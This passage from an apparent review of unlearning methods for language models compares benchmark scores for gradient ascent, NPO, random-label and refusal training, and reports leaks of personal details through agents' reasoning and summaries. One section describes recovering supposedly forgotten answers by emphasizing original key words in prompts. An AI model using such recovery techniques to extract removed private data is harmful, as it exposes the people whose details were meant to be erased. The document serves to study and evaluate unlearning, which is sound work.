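where $F$ is the geometric mean of the true answer's probability, the word overlap and the token accuracy on the forget set. A model that remembers everything can score zero, and so does one that produces only nonsense. The same formula on the retain set gives the retention score. Each cell shows forgetting, then retention.

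| Method | Llama-3-8B, 60 requests | Llama-3-8B, 300 requests | Qwen3-14B, 60 requests | Qwen3-14B, 300 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.62 / 0.68 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Random labels | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.25 / 0.29 | 0.04 / 0.03 |
| NPO | 0.25 / 0.28 | 0.12 / 0.09 | 0.69 / 0.75 | 0.48 / 0.40 |
| Gradient difference | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.55 / 0.48 | 0.87 / 0.85 | 0.52 / 0.44 |
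| NPO with KL term | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.69 / 0.74 | 0.69 / 0.60 |

After 300 requests with either gradient ascent or random labels, neither model could solve any problems on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. On Qwen, random labels failed sooner than ascent. Random labels let a model settle, but at a point where all tokens are equally likely and its output is nonsense. Using refusals or plausible answers as labels might have worked for longer.

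Random labels had no retain term, so only the first three rows compare the forget losses fairly. Ascent fell to zero on both models even with a KL term. NPO's fading updates and the KL term seem to work best together. Gradient difference's scores oddly rose on Llama, possibly because continued training on retain data rebuilt abilities that the early requests had destroyed.

Xu, Du and colleagues' method, FIT, uses both families. It estimates how strongly the model's loss depends on each request, then applies random labels when the dependence is weak, NPO when it is moderate and NPO with a KL term when it is strong. It also skips redundant text and updates only a quarter of the layers. After 300 requests on Llama, it scored 0.73 and 0.71, but only 0.14 and 0.07 without switching between methods.

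### Newer models working as agents

The most recent of these comparisons tests models as agents, which search and look up records in several steps before they answer. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *K-Bench*, fine-tuned three models on personal details of 5,000 invented people and tried to make them forget 1,000 of those people. They counted a leak if a detail appeared anywhere in the agent's output, including its written reasoning and a summary requested afterwards. Their score is

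$$K = (1-\text{leakage})\,(1-|\text{change on retained people}|)\,(1-\text{added breakdowns}),$$

where a breakdown is a run in which the agent fails to complete its task in the required format. The table gives the score, with the share of breakdowns on the forget set in brackets.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.23 (46%) | 0.49 (0%) | 0.23 (37%) |
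| Retrained model | 0.67 (63%) | 0.87 (0%) | 0.93 (6%) |
| Gradient ascent | 0.09 (100%) | 0.00 (100%) | 0.07 (100%) |
| Gradient difference | 0.11 (94%) | 0.25 (73%) | 0.00 (100%) |
| NPO | **0.45** (31%) | 0.32 (55%) | 0.50 (10%) |
| NPO with KL term | 0.35 (45%) | **0.57** (0%) | 0.23 (33%) |
| Refusals, DPO | 0.18 (98%) | 0.30 (45%) | **0.70** (9%) |

The best method is different for each model. Training on refusals gave by far the best result on Qwen, but on Llama and Mistral it scored below the original model before any unlearning.

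Many breakdowns may have little to do with forgetting. As a control, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on plain questions and answers about people outside the forget set, and the agent then broke down in 93% of runs. Training on the question-and-answer format had overwritten the format the agent needed. A method from either family can therefore do badly on this test because of the format of its training examples.

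The results also depend on what counts as a leak. The original Llama model revealed 15% of the details in its final answers, and counting the summary as well raised this to 68%. For some methods, checking only the final answer would have changed the conclusion.

Neither family can help when the detail isn't in the model's weights. When the detail was in the prompt or a searchable database, the Llama agent leaked it on 22% to 86% of questions.

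These results mostly don't cover reasoning models. Yu and colleagues switched off Qwen's reasoning mode when testing for facts stored in the weights. Reasoning text could also leak information. When the researchers put personal details in the prompts of six models that return their reasoning, the reasoning contained the requested detail in 75% to 100% of cases.

### Tuning effort

SimNPO, which ranked first in *OpenUnlearning*, broke the agent on all three models when Yu and colleagues extended their test to 20 published methods. In that larger test, FLAT did best on Llama but broke the agent on Mistral and Qwen. RMU did best on Mistral, and LoKU, which trains small added matrices, did best on Qwen.

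Part of the reversal probably comes from differences in tuning. Dorna and colleagues ran 27 trials of each method with different settings, while Yu and colleagues gave all the methods the same number of passes over the data and mostly the same optimizer settings. Shared settings can put some methods at a disadvantage, because a learning rate that suits one loss can be far too high for another. The agent test also requires skills that TOFU doesn't measure, so the two studies can't show how much of the difference is due to tuning.

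The ranking also depends on the rule for choosing among the trials. Dorna and colleagues chose the settings with the best combination of forgetting and utility, because an operator wouldn't have a retrained model to compare with, but they then included privacy in the final score. This selection favours settings that forget more than retraining would, which lowers the privacy score. NPO and AltPO, which both scored 0.06 for privacy, might have ranked much higher with settings that forgot less.

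### Recoverable or destructive

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, argue that current methods either leave knowledge recoverable or damage the model. They tested gradient ascent and NPO, each with two kinds of retain term, along with task vectors and RMU. They used models with 7 to 14 billion weights and text from news articles, the Harry Potter books and WMDP.

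They measured how much each word in a question contributed to the answer by removing it and recording the change in the answer's probability. On news questions that the model still answered correctly after unlearning, it relied on the same key words as before in 70% of cases, compared with 35% on questions it now got wrong. Emphasizing the original key words in the prompt, without changing the weights, brought back an average of 51% of the news answers and 31% of the Harry Potter answers. For news, the rate ranged from 10% after RMU to 83% after task vectors.

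The test uses the original model to identify the key words, so someone with only the unlearned model couldn't repeat it exactly. It also allows several attempts per question. The WMDP results are weaker evidence because its questions are multiple-choice, and repeated attempts would often find the right answer by chance.

Zhang, Qian and colleagues attribute the damage to losses that penalize every token in the forget set, including common words that the model needs everywhere. This explanation applies to reversed losses, and their study includes no relabelling methods. But the other comparisons suggest that replacing the answers doesn't avoid the dilemma. Random labels destroyed both models in the test of repeated requests. Refusals left the knowledge recognizable in *K-Bench*. The models trained to refuse still picked the right option in 95%, 58% and 86% of multiple-choice questions, compared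 with 11% to 14% for the retrained models. The 86% is for Qwen, on which refusals had the best score.
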